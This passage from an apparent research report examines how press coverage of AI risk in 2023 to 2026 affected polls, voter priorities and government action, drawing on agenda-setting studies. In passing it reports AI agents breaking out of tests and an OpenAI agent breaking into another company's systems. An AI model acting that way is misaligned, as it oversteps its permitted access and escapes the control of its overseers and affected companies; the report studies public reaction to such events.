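If coverage alone caused fear, both groups should have become more afraid, unless they saw very different coverage. Another explanation is that people who follow politics tend to accept messages from leaders on their own side and resist those from the other side, as the political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). When leaders disagree, more news can therefore divide the public. On AI, President Trump opposed slowing development, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted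 a pause.

The AP-NORC poll also fits this explanation. In September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The gap was 9 points in YouGov's early May poll, though some of the difference between the two gaps may come from the pollsters' methods.

The parties disagree less about whether the government should keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about 8 in 10 adults said this was extremely or very important, with similar support in both parties. Republicans may see less danger in the speed of AI development but still want someone to be able to switch the systems off.

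### Concern and priority are different measures

Almost all of these questions measure how people feel about AI on its own. Agenda-setting theory predicts a rise in salience, which depends on how AI compares with other issues. Suppose 80 of 100 voters are very worried about AI but slightly more worried about rent. A pollster who asks about AI will find that 80 percent are very worried, but none of those 80 will name AI if asked for the most important issue.

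In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October 2026, 84 percent of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). A Taiwanese report on the same poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), adds that fewer voters saw such a threat in foreign competition for jobs (74 percent), large companies (73 percent) or illegal immigration (60 percent), and that 62 percent worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future.

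But when pollsters asked about priorities, voters ranked other issues above AI. The economy, health care and the war with Iran came at the top in Gallup's 29 October report, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gave the same order, with half of registered voters calling the economy extremely important and half saying the same of health care. Immigration was also among the leading concerns, even though more voters saw AI than illegal immigration as a threat to workers. The economy also came first for voters of both parties in a Pew Research Center report, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026).

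AI came well behind the economy and living costs in an AP-NORC survey that compared them directly, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Inflation had been the top issue in YouGov's polls for four years, and it reached a new high between 2 and 5 October, less than four weeks after Coxon resigned, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). A month of prominent warnings had not moved AI near the top of the public agenda.

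Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about AI, said that AI was an important consideration but was not, and should not be, the top issue for most Americans, according to 商傳媒.

These rankings may understate how much AI matters to voters, because they list AI separately from issues such as the economy, and some worry about AI can be counted under those issues. If Theusch expects a self-driving truck to take his job, he might tell a pollster that his main issue is the economy. Someone who blames a data centre for their electricity bill might name the cost of living. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56 percent of voters supported limits on building data centres.

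Some polls give voters a list of issues and ask whether each one is extremely important. Voters can give several issues the highest rating, so AI can rise without another issue falling. Other polls let voters choose only one issue from the list, so AI can gain only if another issue loses. Someone testing whether coverage sets the agenda should use the same kind of list before and after the coverage. Most of the questions about AI that pollsters asked in September weren't part of any list.

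### What the coverage can take credit for

Coverage probably caused some of the rise in concern about AI, but the polls can't show how much. Most people learned from the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and few could have worried about the incident without that coverage. But people who became more worried after an accurate report were reacting to the event as well as to the press.

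At the same time, many people may have seen Coxon's post directly on X, heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, and candidates in major races argued about data centres. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, also reported on 15 September that 27 percent of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. That increase had built up over twelve months, so a single resignation can't explain it.

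By October, 57 percent of voters opposed letting the US government use AI to choose targets for military strikes, up from 49 percent in August 2025, according to 商傳媒. The US went to war with Iran during that time. Voters might have changed their minds because of stories about AI, the war itself, or stories about AI in the war.

A poll that was already under way on 8 September would give better evidence. Researchers could compare people who answered just before Coxon's post with similar people who answered just after it. Jobs and electricity bills don't change overnight, so they would be unlikely to explain a sudden jump in concern between the two groups. The jump would still combine the effects of the post, the press coverage and what politicians said about both.

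Only an experiment like King, Schneer and White's could isolate the effect of press coverage. News outlets would need to prepare stories about AI risk and randomly choose the week of publication, and researchers would need to survey people about their priorities as well as count their posts. This would work better for ordinary reporting than for news of a resignation, since no editor would hold a story like Coxon's for a week for the sake of randomization.

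### Whether extinction stories reduce worry about present harms

Critics of the September coverage feared that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had tested this before Coxon resigned, in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick the analysis with the most striking result.

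Participants read randomly assigned news headlines. Some presented AI as a catastrophic danger, some described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and some stressed its benefits. Participants then answered questions about different risks. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, participants who read the catastrophic headlines should have been less worried about those harms than participants who didn't.

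In one study, headlines about catastrophic AI risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but didn't make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that a frightening headline makes readers forget about biased software. But a few headlines in a survey are very different from weeks of coverage, and people may react more strongly when the warning comes from someone who has just quit an AI company. The experiments also took place before AI agents had broken out of tests and into real companies' systems, and those incidents may have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

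Quinnipiac's September poll suggests that the ordering of concerns in Hoes and Gilardi's study also held after real warnings. After three weeks of warnings about AI escaping human control, Americans were asked to choose which concerned them more. 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents doing it on their own. Misuse by people isn't the same as the present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's study, and Quinnipiac published no earlier figure alongside this one, so some people may have switched during those weeks.

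Critics could accept these results and still object that front pages and hearings can cover only a limited number of issues, even if readers can worry about extinction and discrimination at once. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't show which of those worries editors and lawmakers act on.

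## How coverage changes what lawmakers attend to

News coverage can get officials to act on a problem they would otherwise ignore. The effect seems strongest on quick, easy actions such as a speech or a small emergency grant. There is much less evidence that coverage changes laws, and heavy coverage may even slow a bill down. A study of 2017 to 2019 found that members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the *New York Times* wrote more about it, but weekly totals can't show whether lawmakers were following the newspaper or the newspaper was following them.

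### Kingdon's policy windows

Interviews by the political scientist John Kingdon for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) suggested that the press mattered less in Washington than he had expected. Over four years, he conducted 247 interviews with congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and others who worked on US health and transport policy. The media came up as important in 26 percent of the interviews, compared with 84 percent for interest groups and 66 percent for academics and other researchers. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, quote his conclusion that cases of media importance were "fairly rare".

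Kingdon thought that three processes run mostly separately: officials come to see some conditions as problems, specialists work on proposals (often for years), and the political mood changes with elections and new governments. A policy window opens when a crisis or an election briefly brings these together. A policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for someone with a proposal ready, can then attach it to the problem getting the most attention.

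In this account, a news story can help create an opportunity to change policy but rarely supplies the proposal. The events of September 2026 fit fairly well, because Coxon resigned weeks before an election and Senator Sanders already wanted AI safeguards.

Kingdon's interviews may still have understated the influence of the press. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) points out that the people he interviewed were as likely to be the source of a news story as its audience. A Senate aide who briefs a reporter won't feel that the resulting article influenced her, even if it alerts forty other offices to the issue. She may also forget where she first heard of a problem.

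### Long calm and sudden bursts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the press a bigger role. They observed that most policies hardly change for years and then change a great deal at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. A legislature can't attend to everything, so it leaves most subjects to small groups of specialists, companies and committee members. People who keep losing inside such a group have a reason to look for a larger audience, which the press can provide.

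Nuclear power is their best-known example. Specialists ran US nuclear policy with little interference while most people associated nuclear power with economic growth. When coverage turned to health risks and accidents, the courts and more congressional committees got involved, and the specialists lost control of the policy.

During a burst, attention in one place raises attention in another, which researchers call positive feedback. Wolfe and colleagues describe how this happened with crime in the US. Violent crime rose quickly from the late 1960s, and press coverage, public concern and congressional attention rose with it. Public concern fell in the 1970s as people worried more about the economy, but coverage and congressional attention stayed fairly high. Federal spending on crime climbed steeply from the mid-1980s, and the cycle continued after the crime rate had stopped rising.

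Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the press helped keep the cycle going, but neither invented the crime wave nor caused Congress to take it up. They therefore think researchers should spend less time asking who leads whom. This is reasonable advice for explaining crime policy, but anyone who wants to know whether editors have too much power still needs to know how often editors start such a cycle.

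The economist Anthony Downs was more interested in how attention ends. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described an issue-attention cycle with five stages:

1. A problem exists, and experts know about it, but most people don't.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that someone can fix it.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices.
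4. Interest gradually falls as people get discouraged or bored.
5. Another issue takes over, though the agencies and programmes set up in the second stage often survive.

Downs expected this cycle for problems that don't trouble most people every day, come from arrangements that benefit many people, and stop being exciting. The danger of losing control of AI meets the first two conditions. Downs also expected enthusiasm to fade once the costs of a solution became visible, as they would with a pause in training. But AI companies keep disclosing new incidents, so the subject may stay exciting longer than river pollution did. Gallup's polls only partly fit the theory, because worry about AI fell for two years after 2023 and then rose again.

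Baumgartner and Jones agree with Downs that a short burst of attention can have lasting effects if it creates an agency or a law. They would therefore judge the coverage of September 2026 by whether it leaves an agency or law in place after newspapers turn to other subjects.

### Speeches and laws

Research on whether the press sets the political agenda produced contradictory results for decades. Only eighteen empirical studies existed by the mid-2000s, according to *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda*, and more than thirty followed between 2005 and 2015. *One concept, many interpretations* lists some studies that found a strong influence and others that found none. In a 1977 study that found none, Jack Walker found that the *New York Times* had followed the US Senate's agenda.

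Walgrave and Van Aelst argued that studies of how news coverage affects politicians' attention had often examined different things, and that the results could depend on the outlets, issue, country and period. They expected politicians to respond more to the news in ordinary times than during election campaigns, when parties have already chosen their themes. They also expected opposition politicians to respond more than governments, because bad news helps the opposition.

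The kind of action matters too. Symbolic action includes speeches, parliamentary questions and most hearings, while substantive action includes laws, budgets and enforcement. Walgrave and Van Aelst also distinguish fast responses from slow ones. A senator's speech the day after a resignation is fast and symbolic, and a law passed a year later is slow and substantive.

Press coverage probably affects what politicians talk about more than what they pass. A senator can give a speech without anyone's agreement, and may get news coverage in return, but a US law normally needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. Researchers will therefore probably find more press influence if they count speeches than if they count laws. Symbolic action can still be important, because a hearing can produce evidence for a later bill, and a senator who promises a bill will find it harder to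 drop the subject.

Lawmakers' response may also be out of proportion to the number of stories. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) studied hearings in Congress during media storms, which are sudden surges of coverage of one issue. If the effect isn't linear, 100 stories in one week could prompt more hearings than the same 100 spread over a year. The coverage of Coxon's resignation was clearly a storm, so studies of ordinary weeks may be a poor guide to its effect.

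### When the Olympics push a disaster off the news

The best evidence that coverage changes what a government does comes from foreign disaster relief. A serious earthquake is more likely than a minor one to get both news coverage and aid, so the two would be correlated even if coverage had no effect. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) therefore looked for something that affected coverage but was unrelated to how badly people needed help.

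Two similar storms in India illustrate how competing news may affect disaster aid. In May 1999, a storm killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US ambassador did not declare a disaster. About a year earlier, a storm had killed 250 people when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the ambassador declared a disaster, which released American aid.

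Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The evening news covered about 10 percent of them, and about 20 percent received American relief. They measured competing news by whether a disaster happened around the time of an Olympic Games and by "news pressure", the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories over the next 40 days.

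When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster was 4 percentage points less likely to make the news and 3 points less likely to receive relief. If the extra news affected relief only by pushing the disaster off the air, a simple division gives the effect of coverage:

effect of coverage = fall in relief ÷ fall in coverage = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

Coverage would then raise the chance of relief by 75 percentage points. The same calculation for the Olympics gives 6 ÷ 5, or 120 points, which is impossible and shows how imprecise these estimates are. Using both measures together gives an estimated effect of about 68 points, with a standard error of 25 points, so the data are consistent with an effect of about 20 points or more.

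This large effect applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news in a quiet week but not in a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have received aid regardless of coverage, and many small floods would have received none. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that the average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points.

Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether the Olympics reduce disaster relief by distracting officials directly, rather than by displacing news coverage of disasters. They removed the games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which had caused political disputes, and relief still fell during the remaining games. They also removed the third of disasters with the most competing news each year, since a huge story might occupy officials too. The effects were similar or larger, and officials are unlikely to become more generous merely because little is on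 television.

The study also found that a drought must kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. An AI agent's escape from a test resembles the volcano because it is sudden and easy to cover on television, while software that wrongly refuses benefits to a few people in every town is more like the drought. If officials follow the news on AI as they do in disaster relief, they will neglect the second kind of harm even when it does more damage.

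But disaster relief is an unusually easy decision. An ambassador could release up to $25,000 (later $50,000) without a vote in Congress, and hardly anyone in Washington objects to helping flood victims. An AI law has powerful opponents and takes much longer. Eisensee and Strömberg also couldn't tell why coverage affected relief. Viewers may have put pressure on officials, or officials may have wanted the good publicity.

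Researchers could run a similar test on AI incidents by comparing those that became public in busy and quiet news weeks. A company could save its worst news for a busy week, so accidents and court rulings would make better test cases, since companies can't choose their dates.

In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, Snyder and Strömberg studied how local newspaper coverage affects members of the House. Newspapers cover a member more when most of their readers live in that member's district. When states redraw district boundaries, some districts stop matching the area a newspaper serves, and coverage of the local member falls for reasons unrelated to the member's work. Voters in these districts knew less about their representatives, who in turn did less for them, for example by testifying at hearings less often. The districts also received less federal money. So coverage can affect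 substantive decisions in Congress, at least when it helps voters see who is responsible.

### How attention can slow a bill

Press coverage can also slow a bill's passage. In *Putting on the Brakes or Pressing on the Gas?* (2012), Michelle Wolfe measured how long it took to pass the bills that became law in the US Congress of 2005–06. Bills that received more coverage took longer, although the effect of heavy coverage faded over time.

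In their 2013 article, Wolfe and colleagues report that coverage affected the speed of lawmaking but had no direct effect on whether a bill passed. Wolfe used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a bill will pass in the next period if it hasn't passed already. If a bill has a 2 percent chance of passing each week, it will take 50 weeks on average. If coverage cuts that chance to 1 percent, the average wait doubles to 100 weeks, even if the bill is just as likely to pass eventually.

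Wolfe argues that press coverage brings in new people with new objections. A bill that three companies and a subcommittee have already agreed on can move quickly while nobody else is paying attention. Once it makes the front page, unions and state governors want changes. Their involvement might be good for democracy even if it is bad for the bill's supporters.

Controversy could also explain some of the delay, because a bill that many people oppose will attract reporters and take longer to pass anyway. Wolfe controlled for other factors but could not assign coverage to bills at random. In a thesis on immigration bills, Schuck (2025) found the same delay, but also found that heavy coverage of illegal immigration could kill bills at the introductory and committee stages. The two results differ on whether coverage stops bills, perhaps because immigration divides the parties more than most subjects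 do. AI could become more like immigration if Democrats and Republicans continue to move apart on it.

Other research also suggests that the press has limited influence on the content of laws. In *The media's role in lawmaking*, Melenhorst studied a bill that she thought the media were especially likely to have influenced. She interviewed politicians and journalists and compared the coverage with parliamentary documents. Politicians did refer to the news, but mostly to support positions they already held. *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News* examined US spending on defence, welfare and health, and found that coverage mostly reflected policy. This doesn't contradict the disaster study, because defence budgets have large permanent lobbies and almost nobody in Washington is paid to lobby for flood victims in India.

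### Reporters and officials who work together

Officials sometimes prepare their response to a story before the public has seen it. David Protess and colleagues studied this in *The Journalism of Outrage* (1991), which follows six investigations by American news organisations in the 1980s. Reporters told the researchers about their stories in advance, so the researchers could interview citizens and officials before and after publication.

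The first investigation was an NBC television report from 1981 about fraud in home health care. The researchers asked some Chicago residents to watch it and others to watch a different programme. Those who saw the report became more concerned about the problem, and so did government officials. But angry viewers don't seem to have caused the response in Congress, because NBC's reporters and Senate staff had planned hearings together before the broadcast.

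In several of the exposés that Protess and colleagues studied, reporters and officials formed a kind of coalition. The reporters got documents and an official response to put in the story, and the officials got publicity for a reform they already wanted. The researchers found that events often didn't follow what they called the mobilisation model, the common belief that an exposé angers the public, who then demand action from their representatives.

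Press influence is hard to measure from dates. If a hearing follows a story by three days, the story seems to have caused it, even if a Senate aide had booked the room a month earlier. Private briefings by AI companies make the cause even harder to work out. An official who acted the week after Anthropic's October disclosure might have been responding to the company's briefing, the coverage or both.

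### AI in Congress and the Times, 2017 to 2019

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested how attention to AI moved between the public, the press and Congress. He collected three sets of material from January 2017 to December 2019:

- 4,895,518 public posts on Twitter (now X) that used the hashtag #AI
- 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress
- 5,773 *New York Times* articles that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence"

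AI was a minor subject in Congress at the time. Of the about 1.1 million tweets members posted in those three years, about one in 750 was about AI, and more than half of the members who used Twitter never mentioned AI.

Schiff also used keyword lists to sort the material by frame. The innovation frame covered growth and business, and the competition frame covered China, Russia and military power. The ethics frame included words such as "bias", "privacy", "safe", "threat" and "human control", so it mixed present harms with fears of losing control of AI. One message could count under several frames.

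He first compared two groups at a time in the same week. For Congress and the *Times*, the basic equation is:

Congress(t) = β₀ + β₁ × Times(t) + ε(t)

Here t is the week, and β₁ is the number of extra congressional tweets associated with one extra article. The error term ε(t) covers everything else. Tweet counts in one week tend to resemble those in the week before, so Schiff modelled the pattern in the errors to avoid mistaking a shared trend for influence.

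He reported the results for a rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series normally varies from week to week. A rise of that size in *Times* coverage went with 0.87 more tweets about AI from the whole of Congress, which he calculated as an increase of 13.1 percent. The table gives the increases for each pair of groups, with an asterisk where the result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level:

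| Rise in messages from | Increase among | All AI messages | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Times* | Congress | 13.1%* | 13.6% | 18.0%* | 3.7% |
| Public | Congress | 22.4%* | 13.1% | 20.2%* | 3.7% |
| Congress | *Times* | 8.5%* | 6.1% | 9.0%* | 1.2% |
| Congress | Public | 2.4%* | 2.8% | 1.7%* | 1.4% |

The relationship between Congress and the *Times* ran both ways, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. Public tweets were more closely linked to Congress than the newspaper was. The *Times* and public tweets were not significantly linked in either direction, so the newspaper doesn't appear to have influenced Congress by first getting people on Twitter to talk about AI.

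The percentages make the changes look larger than they are, and their size depends on the baseline. Schiff used a baseline of 6.66 congressional tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years is about 9.5 a week. With that baseline, the increases in the first column would be about 9 percent for the *Times* and 16 percent for the public.

Schiff then put all three groups into one model, called a vector autoregression. It predicts each group's messages from the earlier messages of all three groups. With two weekly lags, the equation for Congress looks like this:

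C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + c₁N(t−1) + c₂N(t−2) + d₁P(t−1) + d₂P(t−2) + e(t)

C stands for Congress, N for the *New York Times* and P for the public. Schiff used the weekly change in each series so that three rising trends wouldn't look like influence. The b terms measure how strongly Congress follows its own past, the c terms how strongly it follows the newspaper, and the d terms how strongly it follows the public. If c₁ were 0.05, an increase of 20 articles last week would predict one extra congressional tweet this week. The *Times* and the public each have an equation of the same form.

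A change in one series affects the others, which then affect it in turn, so the separate numbers are hard to interpret. Researchers instead simulate a sudden rise in one series and follow its effects over the next few weeks. In Schiff's simulation, a rise in public tweets led to more tweets from Congress. A rise in *Times* coverage had a smaller effect, with a margin of error that included zero. Earlier public tweets accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional tweets about AI, and earlier *Times* coverage for 4 to 5 percent. Congressional tweets had little effect on public tweets or *Times* coverage in this model.

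### What the tweets can't settle

Schiff's strongest results come from messages in the same week, which makes it hard to say who influenced whom. In weekly data, the rush of posts, stories and promises after Coxon's resignation would be a single data point. When he left out the same week and used only the previous one, two or three weeks, the effects shrank and were no longer significant. The three-way simulation doesn't fully avoid this problem, because when two series jump together, that kind of calculation assigns the shared movement to whichever series the researcher puts first.

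Outside events could also have influenced all three groups. In February 2019, President Trump signed an order that set up a national AI initiative. That gave newspapers a reason to write about AI that week, and it gave members of Congress a reason to post about it whether or not they read the newspapers. Schiff acknowledged that his models didn't account for such events or for elections.

The study may have missed a real effect of ethics coverage on Congress. A rise in ethics coverage in the *Times* went with 13.6 percent more ethics tweets from Congress, about the same as for AI in general, but the result wasn't significant (p = 0.079). Congress posted only about two or three such tweets a week, so even a real effect would have been hard to detect. The keywords also missed about 30 percent of the public's ethics tweets. The study therefore doesn't show that Congress ignored warnings about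 AI. The share of congressional AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost nothing to about half in three years. In public tweets it rose only from about 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent, so lawmakers must have got most of their interest from somewhere else.

"The public" in this study means people who used the hashtag #AI. Schiff notes that these users were probably younger, more educated and more often male than Americans in general, and many probably liked AI. He used the *Times* mainly as another sign of the national mood, not to represent the whole press. A story that Fox News or local television covered heavily but the *Times* didn't wouldn't appear in his data.

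Tweets are a reasonable measure of attention, because other research has found that politicians raise similar issues on Twitter, in press releases and in parliament. But tweeting is about the easiest symbolic action a politician can take. Even if *Times* coverage caused all those extra tweets, the study would not show whether it led to any laws.

### The German debate, and research after ChatGPT

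*Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024) compares how people discussed AI in Germany's parliament, a government consultation and two national newspapers. It covers November 2017 to November 2019, a year either side of the government's national AI strategy. The researchers coded 6,421 statements by politicians, companies, scientists and others, and used software to count the policy subjects mentioned in 4,038 documents.

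Newspapers and the consultation concentrated on technology, while members of parliament talked more about government operations, international cooperation, civil rights, work and education. Parties tended to connect AI to subjects they already cared about. The Greens, for instance, linked it to the environment and transport, and the far-right AfD to crime. Much as in Melenhorst's study, politicians used a new subject to repeat old positions.

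Lemke and colleagues also measured how closely each place's priorities matched those of the national strategy:

| Where people discussed AI | Correlation with the strategy |
|---|---|
| Government consultation | 0.90 |
| Newspapers | 0.77 |
| Parliament | 0.51 |

The researchers didn't test who influenced whom, so this comparison doesn't rank the groups by influence. People in the consultation were commenting on parts of the strategy, so they naturally discussed its subjects. The newspapers may have matched it better than parliament did because reporters were covering the government's plans. The two governing parties stayed close to the strategy's priorities, so much of parliament's difference from it came from the opposition.

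Both studies end before ChatGPT, when few voters or lawmakers had used an AI system that could hold a conversation. Stanford University's AI Index found that mentions of AI in the world's legislatures nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023, soon after media attention had risen tenfold in six months. The timing is consistent with the press influencing lawmakers, but lawmakers could also try ChatGPT themselves. The newspaper study by Trein, Maggetti and colleagues runs to July 2025, but it compares how newspapers framed regulation and doesn't follow what legislators did.

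A better study of the years since 2022 would use daily data and many outlets. It would count hearings, bills and votes separately from posts, and record when companies briefed officials privately. Researchers could then check whether AI incidents that became public during a war or an election got fewer hearings than similar incidents in quieter weeks.

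## Three cases of coverage and government action, 2023 to 2026

In three cases between 2023 and 2026, press coverage of an AI danger led officials to respond within days, sometimes hours. But the laws and institutions that followed mostly grew out of existing plans. Britain had announced an AI taskforce before the 2023 open letters. A California bill on chatbots had passed one chamber before Reuters exposed Meta's internal rules, and a bill on the most advanced AI models was pending in the US Congress weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned. Coverage seems to have affected the speed and purpose of these plans more than whether they existed.

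### Four tests for tracing influence

1. Did the coverage come before the action?
2. Do officials or documents cite it?
3. What else was pushing the same way?
4. Was the result symbolic or substantive?

Timing is a hoop test, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's term for a test that can rule out an explanation but can't prove one. A story published in September can't have caused a bill drafted in June. It could still have changed the bill's wording by December, so it helps to compare versions of the bill.

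Citations are better evidence of influence, but Melenhorst found that politicians often quote the news to support what they already wanted. The strength of this evidence depends on how often officials would cite a story that hadn't influenced them. Suppose a story is as likely as not to have influenced a minister. If ministers cite 80 percent of the stories that influence them and 40 percent of those that don't, a citation raises the odds of influence to 2 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.4), or 67 percent.

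A private memo would be better evidence because it isn't written to impress voters. If 40 percent of ministers influenced by coverage leave such a memo and 5 percent of other ministers do, finding one raises the odds that a minister was influenced from even to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why public statements are weak evidence. Most of the evidence in all three cases consists of speeches, letters and press releases.

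Other pressures are the hardest to account for, because warnings about AI tend to coincide with new products, lobbying and elections. For the fourth test, declarations count as symbolic and enforceable orders as substantive.

### Britain in 2023

On 13 March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence strategy, the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's open letter is dated nine days later. In April, ministers gave the taskforce its first £100 million and presented it mainly as a way to help Britain build and adopt safe AI. The taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, predates the letters, so they can't have created it.

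They may have changed its purpose. The March letter asked companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. It became a big story around 29 March, the day ministers published a white paper on AI regulation. The white paper proposed no new AI law or regulator, and mentioned existential risk only in passing. Officials must have written nearly all of it before the letter made news, so it is a good record of British policy before the coverage.

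Ten weeks later, Britain was organising a world summit on AI safety:

- 1 May: The *New York Times* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has left Google and is warning about the technology.
- 24 May: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A joint statement afterwards includes "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes the one-sentence statement on extinction.
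- 7 June: Sunak announces the summit.
- 18 June: The government appoints the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce.
- 26 October: Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute.
- 1–2 November: The summit takes place at Bletchley Park.

Press coverage can reasonably be credited with some of this change. On 30 May, Sunak said that people would be concerned by reports that AI posed existential risks, and that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. He was responding to the reports and to the worry they might cause, which is close to what agenda-setting theory predicts. In October, he read out the full extinction statement in the speech that announced the institute. This is good evidence that the statement was useful to him, though he could have learned of it without press coverage.

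The timing limits how much the May statement could have influenced the government. Downing Street had used the word "existential" six days before the statement came out, and a government is unlikely to have thought up a world summit in the eight days after it. The March letter and Hinton's departure came early enough to have had some influence, though Sunak never took up the letter's main request, a pause.

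Advisers turned general alarm into specific plans. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, helped prepare the summit as the prime minister's representative. Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies, steered the taskforce towards research on the safety of the most advanced models. In September 2023, Politico described a wider group around the government with links to effective altruism, a movement in which some members give high priority to preventing human extinction.

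The advisers were also part of the coverage. In April, Hogarth wrote a long essay for the *Financial Times* calling for companies to slow down the race to "God-like AI", and two months later he had a government job. The essay probably helped him get it, although he was already known for an annual report on the state of the industry. Two days before Sunak announced the summit, Clifford told TalkTV that within about two years AI could enable threats that killed many people, though not everyone. Some headlines reported this as two years to save the world, and Clifford complained that they had lost his meaning. Those stories originated with the government's own adviser, so they can't be counted simply as outside pressure on it.

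The companies had a different kind of power. The heads of all three had met Sunak privately before they signed the extinction statement. In June, Sunak said the companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. No British law required this, so the companies could decide how much testing the government did. They also had reason to prefer voluntary tests to a law, though their concern may still have been sincere.

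Other factors also encouraged the government to act. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, G7 leaders had discussed AI in Japan in May, and the European Union was writing its AI Act. Sunak also wanted to show that Britain could lead in technology after leaving the EU.

The results were mixed. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed, recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but didn't require anyone to do anything. The institute had staff, money and work to do, but no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release. In his October speech, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate. In July 2024, the new Labour government promised a law on the most powerful models, but then delayed it.

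The risks discussed at the summit also resembled those in the news. The organisers had concentrated on the most advanced models, as had the extinction warnings. Before the meeting, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, complained in an open letter that it left out the people AI already affected. Press coverage, advisers and companies all emphasised the risks from advanced models, so we can't tell from the resemblance which of them influenced the summit most.

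### Reuters and Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, officials reacted to internal Meta chatbot standards that they could not have known about without the press. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters had obtained more than 200 pages of the standards, which allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages allowing this after Reuters asked about them.

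Horwitz published on 14 August, and the responses came quickly:

| Days after publication | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, call for an investigation |
| 1 | Hawley opens one through the Senate subcommittee he chairs, and demands documents from Meta |
| 11 | 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, warn AI companies that they will answer for knowingly harming children |
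| 33 | Hawley's subcommittee hears from parents whose children had used chatbots |
| 60 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signs one bill on companion chatbots and vetoes a stricter one |
| 75 | Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduce a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors |

This case easily passes the first two tests. Hawley's letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, relied on the Reuters report, and the attorneys general cited the same internal rules. Because the document had been secret, only the report can explain why senators began discussing it that day. Public opinion also had no time to form and influence them.

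In April 2025, while still at the *Wall Street Journal*, Horwitz had reported that Meta's chatbots would talk about sex with users who said they were children. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured. That story seems to have drawn a much smaller response than the August one, though the subject, company and reporter were the same. The main difference was that the August story included a document showing Meta had approved such conversations in writing. Timing may have mattered too, since concern about chatbots and children was growing through the year.

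Much of that concern was about other companies. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, after her teenage son killed himself. Twelve days after the Reuters story, the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his death. Both families testified at Hawley's hearing, so it was also a response to their lawsuits, which had received heavy coverage of their own.

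The California law shows how much harder it is to trace substantive action to press coverage. State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill, SB 243, in January 2025, and the state senate had passed it by June. It requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine when users could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. For users the company knows are minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures to prevent sexually explicit material. TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported that Raine's death had given the bill momentum and that the bill also responded to the leaked Meta rules.

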